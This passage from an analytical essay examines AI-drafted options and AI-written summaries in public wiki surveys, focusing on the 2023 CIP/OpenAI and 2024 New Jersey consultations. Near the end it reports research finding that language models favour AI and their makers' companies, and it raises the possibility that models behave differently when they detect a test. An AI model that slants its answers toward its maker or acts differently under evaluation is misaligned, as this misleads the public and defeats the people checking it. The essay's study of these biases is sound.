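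General-purpose models did worse as judges, and their correlation with people's ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any measure, so the council would learn little by asking a chatbot whether a summary is fair. Judging whether a summary has left something out seems particularly hard. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared models' ratings with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put everything in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. When the models rated how well summaries covered long government reports, their tau was at most 0.02, while BLANC, an older automatic measure, reached 0.58.

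*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) suggests checking a summary's structure by mapping the arguments around each proposal in a European Parliament debate and comparing that map with one made from the summary. The method is a proof of concept, and a wiki survey rarely contains arguments to map. The council has an easier task because its options are already numbered and scored. A few lines of code can find every option that a summary omits, including those that only one group of residents liked.

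### The "Analysis" page on All Our Ideas

A flyer for the New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Task Force's 2024 survey shows four tabs on the current version of All Our Ideas: Intro, Voting, Results and Analysis. The flyer says that AI tools created the answer choices and human experts edited them, but it has no similar notice about the analysis. The New Jersey Office of Innovation's page for the survey, *AI and You*, explains how to vote and what the task force will do with the results, but doesn't mention the Analysis tab.

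The platform's owner, Citizens Foundation, is not much more specific. It advertises live results dashboards and, for wiki surveys inside Your Priorities, AI analytics. Given this and the earlier announcement of "GPT-4 integration", a language model probably writes at least part of the Analysis page. None of these descriptions specify whether the model receives the whole ranking or only the top options, whether it gets vote counts, or what its prompt is. The page could therefore contain any of the errors in the faulty bus summary, and no published test measures how often they occur.

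Readers can partly check the page by comparing its claims with the ranking in the adjacent Results tab, provided the text makes clear which options it refers to. Citizens Foundation states that it has published the exact packages behind the New Jersey project as open source, so people who can program can also read the code. The code should show what the software can send to a model, but readers would need a record from the organiser to see what it sent for a particular survey or which model replied.

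If the Analysis page is open during voting, people can read an interpretation of the results before they make their own choices. Salganik and Levy kept the ranked list off the voting screen for this reason, and a written explanation could influence voters more than a list. Organisers should hide the page until voting closes if they can.

Participants may also want to know what became of their own ideas. *Using AI after a participatory process finishes*, a People Powered guide for organisers, suggests using AI to trace each contribution to the final results, but reports few examples of this. A wiki survey with a published log of submissions can do this without AI. If staff had merged a resident's proposal with option 4, the resident could find the merger in the log, then read every sentence on the page that cites that option.

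## Comparing two consultations about AI: OpenAI in 2023 and New Jersey in 2024

All Our Ideas has hosted at least two large consultations about AI. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about new technology, asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe. In the summer of 2024 New Jersey asked workers how generative AI would affect jobs in the state. CIP's staff wrote the starting options for their survey themselves, while New Jersey used language models to draft its starting options.

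### A survey built around tests of AI models

OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to meet some participants, consider the results and respond to them. CIP wanted the results to influence a specific decision, and it chose evaluations, the tests and studies that show what a model does and how it affects people. In a recorded talk, OpenAI Forum's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), CIP's co-founder Divya Siddarth explained that other decisions depend on evaluations, because people can't sensibly choose rules or values for a system they don't understand. Evaluations also avoid the need for compromise. If some people fear manipulation and others fear bias, researchers can test for both.

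Few members of the public could say which evaluations they want, so CIP asked about risks and worked out beforehand what evaluation each likely answer could lead to. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) sets out the three headings under which staff listed possible concerns:

- the nature of the risk, such as technical, ethical, social or environmental
- the "radius of impact", meaning who uses the systems or feels their effects
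- measurement and mitigation, including who should do it, how often, and whether the public should see the results

They then wrote a plain sentence for each concern, producing 92 starting options. For example, "Systems appearing human" became "The language model does not pretend to be human".

The 1,000 participants matched the US census on gender, age, income and region. OpenAI also sent the survey to some ChatGPT users, and CIP does not say whether the published ranking includes their votes. If it does, the ranking does not represent a cross-section of Americans.

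### What CIP's moderators removed

CIP set its moderation rules in advance. Staff removed duplicates, nonsense ("Kkk"), hateful or offensive text, irrelevant remarks ("Want to learn more about this") and anything CIP could not act on. Its example of the last kind is "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." Staff also rewrote some submissions with confusing grammar. They added 44 submissions to the pool, which brought it to 136 options. CIP does not report how many it rejected.

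Most of these rules are ordinary screening, but the rule about action removed a real answer to the question. A person who is asked how to make AI safe for the public may well think that the safest course is not to build it. CIP's design explains the rejection, since a demand to have no models can't be turned into an evaluation of a model. But a legislature could act on that demand, and CIP also hoped to inform regulation.

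The rejection matters because it left voters able to reject AI without rules but unable to choose a world without AI. The option at the opposite extreme, "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers on just let it run wild", stayed in and finished last. CIP cites that result as evidence that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West", but its finding leaves out the low score voters gave to an option calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. The ranking is good evidence that participants preferred some regulation to none, but it doesn't establish how strict they wanted it to be.

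### Could low vote counts explain the top five?

These are the highest and lowest options, in shortened form:

| Place | Option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand how AI works; relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and block harmful questions | 64 |
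| 4 | AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are transparent | 63 |
| 132 | People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| 133 | The model just repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that for nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
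| 136 | No regulations or disclaimers; let AI run wild | 20 |

CIP describes the score as the ratio of wins to losses, but it must be the percentage of wins, as is usual on All Our Ideas. If 67 meant 67 wins for every 100 losses, every option would have lost more often than it won, which is impossible. Option 133 is probably missing a "not" because of a typo, so its low score may measure the opposite of what CIP intended.

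Participants wrote all five top-ranked options. Citizens Foundation concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda rather than just validating it. Submissions made up a third of the pool, so if they had been no different from the starting options, they would have taken all five places about three times in a thousand. They did differ, but the difference may have been that submissions added late had few votes, not that their ideas were better.

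CIP's report gives no vote counts, in total or for each option, so any estimate of this effect needs assumptions. Suppose that people like all 136 options equally, that submissions joined at a steady rate over the two weeks, and that the software drew pairs evenly. The result then depends on how much people voted:

| | 5 votes per person | 20 votes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 5,000 | 20,000 |
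| Votes on a submission that joined halfway | About 40 | About 160 |
| Submissions that reach 63 by luck | About 4 | About 1 |
| Starting options that reach 63 by luck | Fewer than 1 | Almost none |

If CIP's participants cast five votes each, luck alone would produce a top five much like the published one. If they cast 20 each, close to New York's rate, luck would account for about one of the five options. New Jersey's participants averaged 31 responses each. Unless CIP's participants voted much less than people in other surveys, luck probably doesn't explain the whole top five, but one or two of the options may not belong there. In the OpenAI talk, CIP said it planned to publish nearly everything except sensitive personal data. Each option's vote count and the date it was added would mostly show how much of the top five is due to luck.

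The submissions may also have won because they were broad. CIP's staff wrote each starting option to match a particular concern, whereas hardly anyone could object to a submission in favor of AI that helps people and does not hurt them. Other options in the top five combined several demands, so people who cared about hate speech, accuracy or violence could all vote for the same one. An editor following the usual advice would have split them. If breadth explains their success, participants contributed broader, more appealing options rather than risks that the staff had missed.

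Similar options elsewhere in the ranking finished far apart. An option about AI being used to spread misinformation came 8th, while one about AI being used for disinformation came 35th. Two options on assessing the harms of AI tools after their release came 22nd and 33rd. CIP doesn't give scores for these four, and the gaps in points may be small, but the differences in rank are a reason not to rely much on an option's exact place.

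### CIP's findings and OpenAI's response

To interpret the ranking, CIP sorted the options into 15 categories. The table lists them from the highest average score to the lowest:

| Category | Options | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 5 | Human control and monitoring |
| Understanding | 5 | Whether people understand AI and its outputs |
| Governance | 32 | Regulation, accountability and managing risk |
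| Misuse | 19 | Scams, hacking, disinformation, violence |
| Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Accuracy and reliability |
| Advanced AI | 10 | Systems that take over or try to survive |
| Ecosystem | 6 | Monopolies, arms races, open source |
| Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Different treatment of different groups |
| Social and economic | 21 | Jobs, inequality, democracy, the environment |
| Legality | 5 | Copyright and compliance with the law |
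| Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Persuasion, privacy, child safety |
| Cognitive impact | 3 | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity |
| Wellbeing | 4 | Mental and social health |
| Accessibility and who is affected | 9 | Unequal access or impact |
| Non-interference | 3 | Harm from heavy-handed regulation |

The counts add up to 166, so CIP must have placed some of the 136 options in more than one category. Several averages are also based on very few options. In a category of three, one option that scores 20 instead of 50 lowers the average by ten points.

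CIP's finding that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk is better supported, because the governance category has 32 options and still came third. The category is large partly because of the design, since one of the three headings for starting options was measurement and mitigation. But a call for regulation submitted by participants ranked second overall, and CIP acknowledges that the main concerns went beyond the evaluations it had set out to study.

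The finding about overreliance is much weaker. It comes from the top option, which combines public understanding with a warning against overreliance, so someone who voted for it may have cared about only one of these. Cognitive impact, the category CIP links to tests for overreliance, came twelfth. CIP also drew on a discussion between OpenAI and six participants it had chosen from volunteers. One compared AI to GPS, which she thought had stopped people from memorising routes, and said she saw herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT. Her account helps explain the worry, but six volunteers can't show how common it is.

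CIP also found that people feared misuse more than any other type of risk. Based on these results, it recommended that companies monitor AI after release, develop evaluations for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use their models, explain the technology in plain language and create lasting forums for public input.

OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation. It said it had already discussed the risk in the safety document for GPT-4, and pointed to its existing work on AI literacy, its grants for experiments in public input and its network of outside testers. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but named no new evaluation, deadline or change to how it releases models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* and Andresen's *Shaping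 artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (2023) had both said the results were to inform model evaluations and release criteria, but OpenAI's response gives no example of either.

### How New Jersey drafted its options and told workers about it

New Jersey's governor set up an AI Task Force in October 2023, and its working group on jobs ran the "AI and You" survey in summer 2024. In its November 2024 report to the governor, the State of New Jersey says that Policy Synth made thousands of web searches and extracted the main points from hundreds of white papers. AI then helped word short statements for the public, and labour economists on the Task Force oversaw the work. The State calls the mix of 96 options balanced, with 59 challenges, such as job losses, and 37 opportunities, such as new kinds of work.

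The New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Task Force put its notice about AI drafting and expert editing on the survey's opening page. Many workers would have reached the survey through the New Jersey Office of Innovation's page, which had a different notice stating that the State did not endorse the options and that they "reflect a range of opinions". That page didn't mention AI drafting, so a worker could easily have assumed that the opinions came from people. Neither notice named the model or its sources.

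It is unclear whether workers could add options. The Office of Innovation invited them to choose the more important option "or add your own idea!", but the instructions on the survey's opening page covered only voting. Citizens Foundation reports that language models generated 96 statements, and the State describes a list of 96 in its results. If those counts are right, no ideas submitted by workers were put to a vote.

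Workers were invited to contribute, but there is no record of an option that one of them wrote. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation. The OECD's survey received about one submission for every three browser sessions, and at that rate 2,200 workers would have sent in about 700. New Jersey may have turned submissions off, rejected or never reviewed them, or left added options out of its count. If the vote included no options from workers, it was a pairwise vote on a fixed list and lacked the participant-written options that define a wiki survey.

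### From "bigger effect" to "concerns"

The survey asked workers to forecast which of two options would be the "bigger effect" of generative AI on the state's workforce over the next five years. The Office of Innovation, however, told workers to pick the option they thought "more important". The New Jersey Governor's Office, in *Murphy Administration Seeks NJ Worker Input on Generative AI* (2024), also described the survey as being about the most important challenges and opportunities. After the results came in, the State wrote of workers' "deep-seated fears". Citizens Foundation called the answers "ranked concerns" and the whole list "potential problems", although 37 of the options were opportunities.

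A payroll clerk might give a different answer to each version of the question. She may expect the loss of entry-level tasks to be the biggest effect, worry most about software that monitors her, and want the State to spend its money on retraining because the State can provide it. A colleague who expects AI to match people to better jobs has named a big effect but not a concern. The survey recorded only respondents' choices between pairs, and respondents may have read the question differently.

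The highest-ranked option was that privacy law struggles to keep up with AI surveillance. The next four, in order, were that workers will feel less secure in their jobs, older workers will face more unemployment, displaced workers will struggle financially, and AI will take entry-level tasks from people with little education or experience. Many of these are easy to believe, even for someone who doesn't personally fear them.

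Participants leaned heavily towards the negative options. The State reports that almost all of the top 50 were challenges. A random order would have put about 31 there, so the larger number of challenges on the list can't explain the gap. The ranking is also precise. If the nearly 68,000 responses were all valid, independent votes, each option would have appeared about 1,400 times, with a margin of error of roughly ±2.6 points. But the participants chose to take part, and the State acknowledges that they were not a representative sample.

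Responses to a different survey that summer were much more optimistic. New Jersey emailed 64,000 public employees and received 5,158 replies. Of those who responded, 67% expected generative AI to bring workers more positive than negative changes, and only 25% feared losing their jobs. Public employees may feel safer, or the difference may come from the questions, and neither survey used a random sample. The separate poll that Rutgers University ran for the State used a probability-based sample, so it is a better basis for claims about how residents in general feel.

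### From the ranking to four recommendations

The working group used Policy Synth to look for solutions along two tracks. On the research track, the tool identified 20 problem areas from more than 1,000 online sources and generated 1,451 proposals. On the public track, the group arranged the problems that workers had ranked highest into 15 areas, and the tool generated 1,101 proposals from them.

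The group then concentrated on eight areas that, according to Citizens Foundation, appeared on both tracks: economic disparity, falling demand for labour, shifts between occupations, displaced workers, lack of transparency and accountability in AI systems, mental health, older workers, and privacy and surveillance. It took the five best proposals in each, which made a shortlist of 40, and combined and ranked these to reach its recommendations. An appendix to the State's report gives their number as five, but the report itself contains four:

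1. Teach AI skills in schools, colleges and free public courses.
2. Add live monitoring of the job market to the state's career website.
3. Expand programmes that help people change jobs, especially low-income workers.
4. Help very small businesses to adopt generative AI.

Retraining and help with changing jobs clearly respond to the fear of displacement. But none of the four recommendations in the report's executive summary addresses surveillance and privacy law, the subject of the option that workers ranked first, even though privacy was one of the eight areas. It is also unclear which of the top five options led to the advice on small businesses. Experts may have had good reasons for these choices, such as limits on a state's budget or powers, but the State does not give any.

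Citizens Foundation lists free AI training for public servants among the outcomes that followed. But according to the Governor's Office, that training began in early July 2024, before the workers' survey was announced, and drew on the survey of public employees. In Government Technology's *N.J. AI Task Force Report Addresses Workforce, Innovation*, the state's chief AI strategist, Beth Simone Noveck, described everything in the report as something "we're doing, or going to do, or planning to do". This suggests that the State intends to act on the report, but it also makes the survey's influence hard to judge, because the State may have planned some of these measures already.

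### Why agreement between the tracks proves little

Policy Synth supplied material for both the consultation with workers and the search of the research literature, so their agreement on the same eight problems gives the State less reason to take those problems seriously than independent findings would. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* (Biarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch, 2024) describes how the tool works. A user enters a short description of a problem, and a language model writes search queries, lists causes from the pages it finds, and ranks them using the user's criteria and Elo scoring. To find solutions, the tool searches again and removes duplicates and unworkable ideas. It then combines the remaining ideas, keeps a combination if it suits the problem better, and repeats this for several rounds.

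The research track began with a list of problems that Policy Synth had drawn from the web. In the public track, workers voted on statements that AI had drafted from Policy Synth's web research. Even if every worker had voted at random, the top of the ranking would still have consisted of problems that the tool had found. The votes could usefully change which of those problems came first, but they could not confirm that the list was complete. A problem that warehouse workers deal with every day but white papers rarely mention would be missing from both tracks, and the tracks would still agree.

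Concentrating on shared areas also meant that a problem workers considered serious was likely to be dropped if the research track's web search had not identified it. If the eight shared areas match one to one across the two lists, seven of the workers' 15 areas were dropped.

The same working group oversaw both tracks, which also had software in common. The group's expertise may have caught mistakes, but a gap in its knowledge could have affected both tracks. The State would have had a better test if workers had answered an open question before seeing any drafts and different people had sorted the answers.

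### What the comparison can't separate

| | CIP and OpenAI, 2023 | New Jersey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Making AI safe for the public | Effects of generative AI on the state's workforce |
| What the options express | Mostly wishes | Predictions |
| Participants | 1,000 Americans, matched to the census | About 2,200 workers who chose to take part |
| Voting | Two weeks; no total in the report | Three weeks; nearly 68,000 responses |
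| Starting options | 92, written by staff | 96, drafted with AI and edited by experts |
| Submissions in the final pool | 44 | None on record |
| Top five | All submissions | All from the AI-drafted list, if nobody added any |
| Result | Six recommendations and a general response from OpenAI | Four workforce recommendations to the governor |

This table does not establish that people overturn a list written by staff but accept one written by a language model, because the surveys differ in too many other ways. The 2023 survey asked Americans what they wanted, while the 2024 survey asked New Jersey workers what they expected. Participants were recruited in different ways, and CIP added submissions to its pool throughout the voting. With only one survey of each kind, there is no way to tell which of these differences mattered.

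The top fives are a particularly poor measure of what AI drafting does. If New Jersey's pool stayed closed, AI-drafted options were certain to fill all five places, whatever their quality. The CIP staff's own 92 options would also have filled the top five if the staff had rejected every submission.

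## Judging whether AI-drafted options set the agenda

New Jersey's workers ranked 96 AI-drafted options, but their ranking doesn't show how a different list would have changed the result. Starting options can influence a result in four ways, and each needs its own evidence. The table uses the bus survey as an example.

| Route of influence | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| An issue is missing | No option mentions wheelchair access | Passengers often raise the issue when they answer an open question |
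| The wording favours one side | "Give buses a clear run" instead of "Take a lane away from cars" | Randomly chosen groups give the two wordings different scores |
| Early options collect more votes | Midnight buses enter on day one, bike racks in week five | The same proposal does better when it enters earlier |
| What people read first shapes what they submit | People who have read about apps propose more apps | People who happen to see different options submit different kinds of ideas |

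Lists written by people can have all these faults too. AI drafting adds a new problem only if it makes the faults more common, more similar across surveys, or harder to notice.

### Missing issues

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the full results of the job-values experiment that Salganik and Levy cite. In that experiment, published in 1979, Schuman and Presser asked two comparable groups what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a card with five answers, and the other answered freely.

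| Most preferred in a job | Chose it from the card | Gave a similar answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
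| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Some categories in the two columns match only loosely. The researchers compared free answers filed under "stimulating work", for instance, with "accomplishment" on the card. But loose matching can't explain why nearly 60% of the free answers fell outside the card altogether. The card also changed the comparison between men and women. Men were more likely to choose pay and advancement from it, but no such difference appeared in the free answers.

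Researchers, not software, had written that card. When Schuman and Presser rewrote it using the open-ended answers, it covered 58% of the answers people gave when asked openly, up from just over 40%. Asking people first improved the list, though five options were still too few. A pool of 96 options should leave out much less, so these percentages don't apply to New Jersey.

Omissions also have a different effect in a pairwise survey. When a survey lists its answers on a card, people who can't find theirs have to pick another, which makes that answer look more popular than it is. In a pairwise survey, a resident who most wants wheelchair ramps chooses between midnight buses and free fares just as she would if ramps were in the pool. Without ramps, each remaining option's score is based on one fewer opponent, but no option gains her vote as a substitute. The rest of the ranking can therefore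 be sound, and the organiser gets no sign that anything is missing.

A list can also make an issue look more important than it was to anyone beforehand. Kalton and Schuman describe two questions about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion anyway, but when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or fewer did. The "I can't decide" button on All Our Ideas partly serves the same purpose. It accounted for 10% of responses in New York and 7% at the OECD, although some people may have chosen it because they liked both options equally. Workers who had never thought about an AI-drafted concern could still have voted for it, and their votes would look the same as those of workers who had already been very worried about it.

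Free answers can also misrepresent opinion, because people forget things or don't mention what they take for granted. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. But lists became standard for practical reasons, not because they measured opinion better. Free answers were harder and more expensive to code and analyse, as Geer (1991) points out in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* Language models have made that work much cheaper, so an organiser who can afford a model to draft options can probably also afford one to sort people's own answers.

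### Slanted and polished wording

Small differences in wording can matter a lot when people judge one statement at a time. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions are more to blame, and only 43.2% disagreed. The two figures should match, because both count people who blame individuals, but some people evidently agree with whichever statement they are given.

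A pairwise survey avoids this tendency because voters choose between options instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one, but it rarely pairs an option with its opposite. "Give buses a clear run" will usually appear beside an unrelated proposal about fares or stops, so voters don't see that the clear run takes a lane away from cars. Kalton and Schuman report that adding a real alternative to a question often changes the answers substantially. An option worded only in terms of its benefit leaves out that alternative, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

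Even without slant, AI-drafted options have an advantage over what residents type on their phones if voters reward fluent writing. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite product ideas, and the results suggest that this advantage is small on average. Participants' own sentences also finished first in New York and in the 2023 OpenAI survey, so rough wording doesn't prevent an option from winning. But those sentences differed from the organisers' options in content as well as style, so the rankings can't isolate the effect of fluency.

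A cleaner test would show some voters the resident's sentence and others a model's version, then compare the scores. A polished option could win because people like the sentence or because the rewrite has turned it into a more popular proposal, so the test should also ask both groups what they think the proposal would do. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) takes this approach to AI-assisted writing, looking for distortion in how readers see a writer and her opinions rather than in the changes to her text.

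Polished wording may influence a model's choices more than voters' choices. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) cites research in which language models acting as judges tended to favour AI-written text. If the council asks a model to cut a list of residents' ideas and AI drafts down to thirty, that preference could lead the model to remove residents' ideas before anyone votes.

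### Early options and votes

Starting options collect more votes than submissions because they are in the pool for longer, which makes their scores more precise but doesn't raise them. Under the assumptions used earlier for the OpenAI survey, with 20,000 votes, a starting option would appear about 355 times and a submission that joined halfway about 160 times. If each won half its contests, the starting option would have about 178 wins and the submission 80, but both would score 50.

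Being in the survey from the start can become an advantage if the organiser reports wins instead of scores, excludes options with few votes, or shrinks scores towards the average. If the organiser reports unadjusted scores for every option, luck can put late submissions at the top because they have fewer votes.

The order in which people read the options seems to have a small effect. Kalton and Schuman report that the first answer on a written list has a slight advantage. In experiments on four simple questions that interviewers read aloud, any advantage for the first answer was around 2%, at the edge of statistical significance. If the software randomly places options on the left or right, this advantage cancels out.

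Random pairing might not remove one order effect that Kalton and Schuman describe. In studies of abortion and driving standards, asking a specific question first changed people's answers to a general question on the same subject, but asking the general question first did not change their answers to the specific one. A worker who has just read several options about layoffs may likewise judge a broad option about AI differently. Random pairing spreads this effect evenly across the options, but everyone still reads from the same pool. Most of New Jersey's options were challenges, so most workers would have read more bad news than good, whatever the order.

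### What people read before they submit

Most of the evidence on this route comes from writing assistants, programs that suggest how a sentence might continue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first large experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared, which the writer could accept word by word.

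Separate judges then labelled the opinions in the texts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with an assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion. The researchers deliberately made the treatment strong. GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence to bring it back to its original position.

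*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to more contentious subjects. These included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the shift, which surprised the lead author, as Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports. The study appeared in a journal in March 2026.

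A respondent in a wiki survey, however, reads finished options and writes her own idea without suggestions. The closest comparison is in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, which reports that suggestions during writing moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers suggest that people persuade themselves by writing out the biased view. If so, the figures from writing assistants probably overstate how much a list of options can sway respondents.

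Ready-written text can still have some effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* describes a preregistered 2025 experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Seeing an AI summary shifted participants' attitudes, intentions and policy support towards the summary's position. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no difference to intentions or policy support. An option such as "Run buses until midnight" may have less effect, because it gives no reasons, while a summary contains several sentences of argument.

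A wiki survey's organiser needs to know whether reading AI-written text changes the subjects people raise, more than whether it changes their opinions. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied this in *Reactive Writers* (2026), using 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 people, who watched a replay of their own session and explained what they had been thinking. Again the topic was social media, and the assistant used a GPT-3 model with a fixed stance. Many writers were still working out their own ideas when the first suggestion arrived. They judged the suggestion and, if they agreed with it, built on it. They still felt in full control because they could edit anything.

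Writers who saw a suggestion on a topic were much more likely to cover that topic in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly from the assistant. Bhat and colleagues call this algorithmic agenda-setting. Some of the link may instead reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had typed. Someone already moving towards the topic of cyberbullying was more likely to get a suggestion about it.

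Wiki surveys could provide better evidence, because the software draws the pairs largely by chance. One resident may happen to read four options about apps before she submits an idea, while another reads none. If, across hundreds of submissions, residents like the first propose more apps, the options have shaped what people add. The options could also have the opposite effect, since someone who has just read four about apps may decide that apps are covered and propose a bench.

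### Model-written answers in OpenAI's 2025 survey

OpenAI later combined several of these routes when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec.

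Language models wrote the answers. OpenAI's 2025 report describes three answers meant to cover different realistic opinions, plus one from GPT-4o. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which a model listed points of view, a model wrote an answer for each, and the researchers picked four at random. *CoVal* calls the prompts "synthetic", which usually means that a model wrote them, but doesn't say so explicitly.

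Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, after rating six that OpenAI had supplied. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied criteria may have anchored what people wrote. Each new criterion was rated only by its author, because other participants never saw it. This reduced its weight in the fuller of the two scoring methods, which multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The multiplier is 1 for one rater and 2 for 16, so a supplied criterion rated by 16 people could count twice as much as a participant's criterion with the same average rating.

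OpenAI used a model to work out how the Model Spec would rank the same answers that participants ranked, and found that participants agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI says its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. The 80% measures agreement about the order of four answers. A participant who thought all four were bad still had to put one first, and could object only in their written comments and criteria.

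### Whether models favour AI and its makers

The points so far apply to a survey on any subject. When the subject is AI, the drafting tool also comes from the industry that people are being asked to judge. This conflict of interest gives an organiser good reason to check the options, but it isn't evidence that they are slanted. To find out whether they are, someone has to compare what models write about AI with what they write about a similar subject, or with what people think.

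Trabelsi and colleagues made such comparisons with 11 models. They first asked the models for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what business to start. The prompts didn't mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often it ought to appear, so the researchers treat this figure as a description, not as proof of bias.

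Their salary test used 2,004 American job records as a benchmark, matching AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, and all 11 models overestimated more for AI jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimates by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. The models also overestimated the number of qualifications awarded by AI courses by about 28% more than for similar computing courses, so a general bias in favor of technology does not fully explain the pattern.

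The lean measured here is towards AI as a field. A model with this lean might draft too many options about well-paid new jobs. New Jersey's list had more challenges than opportunities, which suggests that the prompt and the editing can remove the lean. Citizens Foundation describes the model's drafts as "challenge statements", so the team probably asked for problems.

Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Bojic and colleagues, in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People's own attitudes are mixed. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, a 2026 survey of public attitudes, 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. A balanced list has to offer these people both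 hopes and fears, and a single rating of how positive the list is would not show whether it does.

A model might also favour the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for this in a preregistered experiment with 21 models, three from each of seven companies. The models responded to 25 kinds of prompt about 206 news stories, each of which reflected badly on one of the companies, and other models rated how favourable each response was to that company. The researchers estimated how much more favourable a company's models were about its own stories, after allowing for differences between stories, prompts, models and judges, on a scale from 0 (no loyalty) to 1 (complete loyalty).

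| Company | Lean towards itself | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the judges' five-point scale, these leans amount to about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Nobody would notice the smaller one in a single answer. For all four companies with a clear lean, the newest model leaned the least. This could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at detecting a test and behaving differently during it.

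Google, Meta and Alibaba have as much reason as the others to want good publicity, yet their models showed no clear lean. A conflict of interest is therefore a poor predictor of which models are slanted. Models can also lean when no company stands to gain. In the 2025 study *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, models told that they were "Kingo", a fictional model, strongly preferred Ramp AI, the fictional company that had supposedly trained them. Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies caused the leans deliberately, accidentally or not at all.

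These results raise more concern about using models to explain a survey than to draft one. An option such as "AI will take entry-level jobs" names no company, but summarising a ranking critical of the model's own maker is much the same task as in Finke and Casper's experiment. Some of their prompts mentioned regulation. In one, they asked DeepSeek's model whether a claim that DeepSeek had improperly taken OpenAI's data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and its reply was no. The researchers picked that reply as an extreme case, so it isn't representative of the others. A lenient answer about one scandal also doesn't establish that the same model would leave strict regulation off a list of policy options.

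Because New Jersey's notices did not name the model that drafted the options, workers could not look up whether anyone had measured a bias in it.

### The case for and against AI drafting

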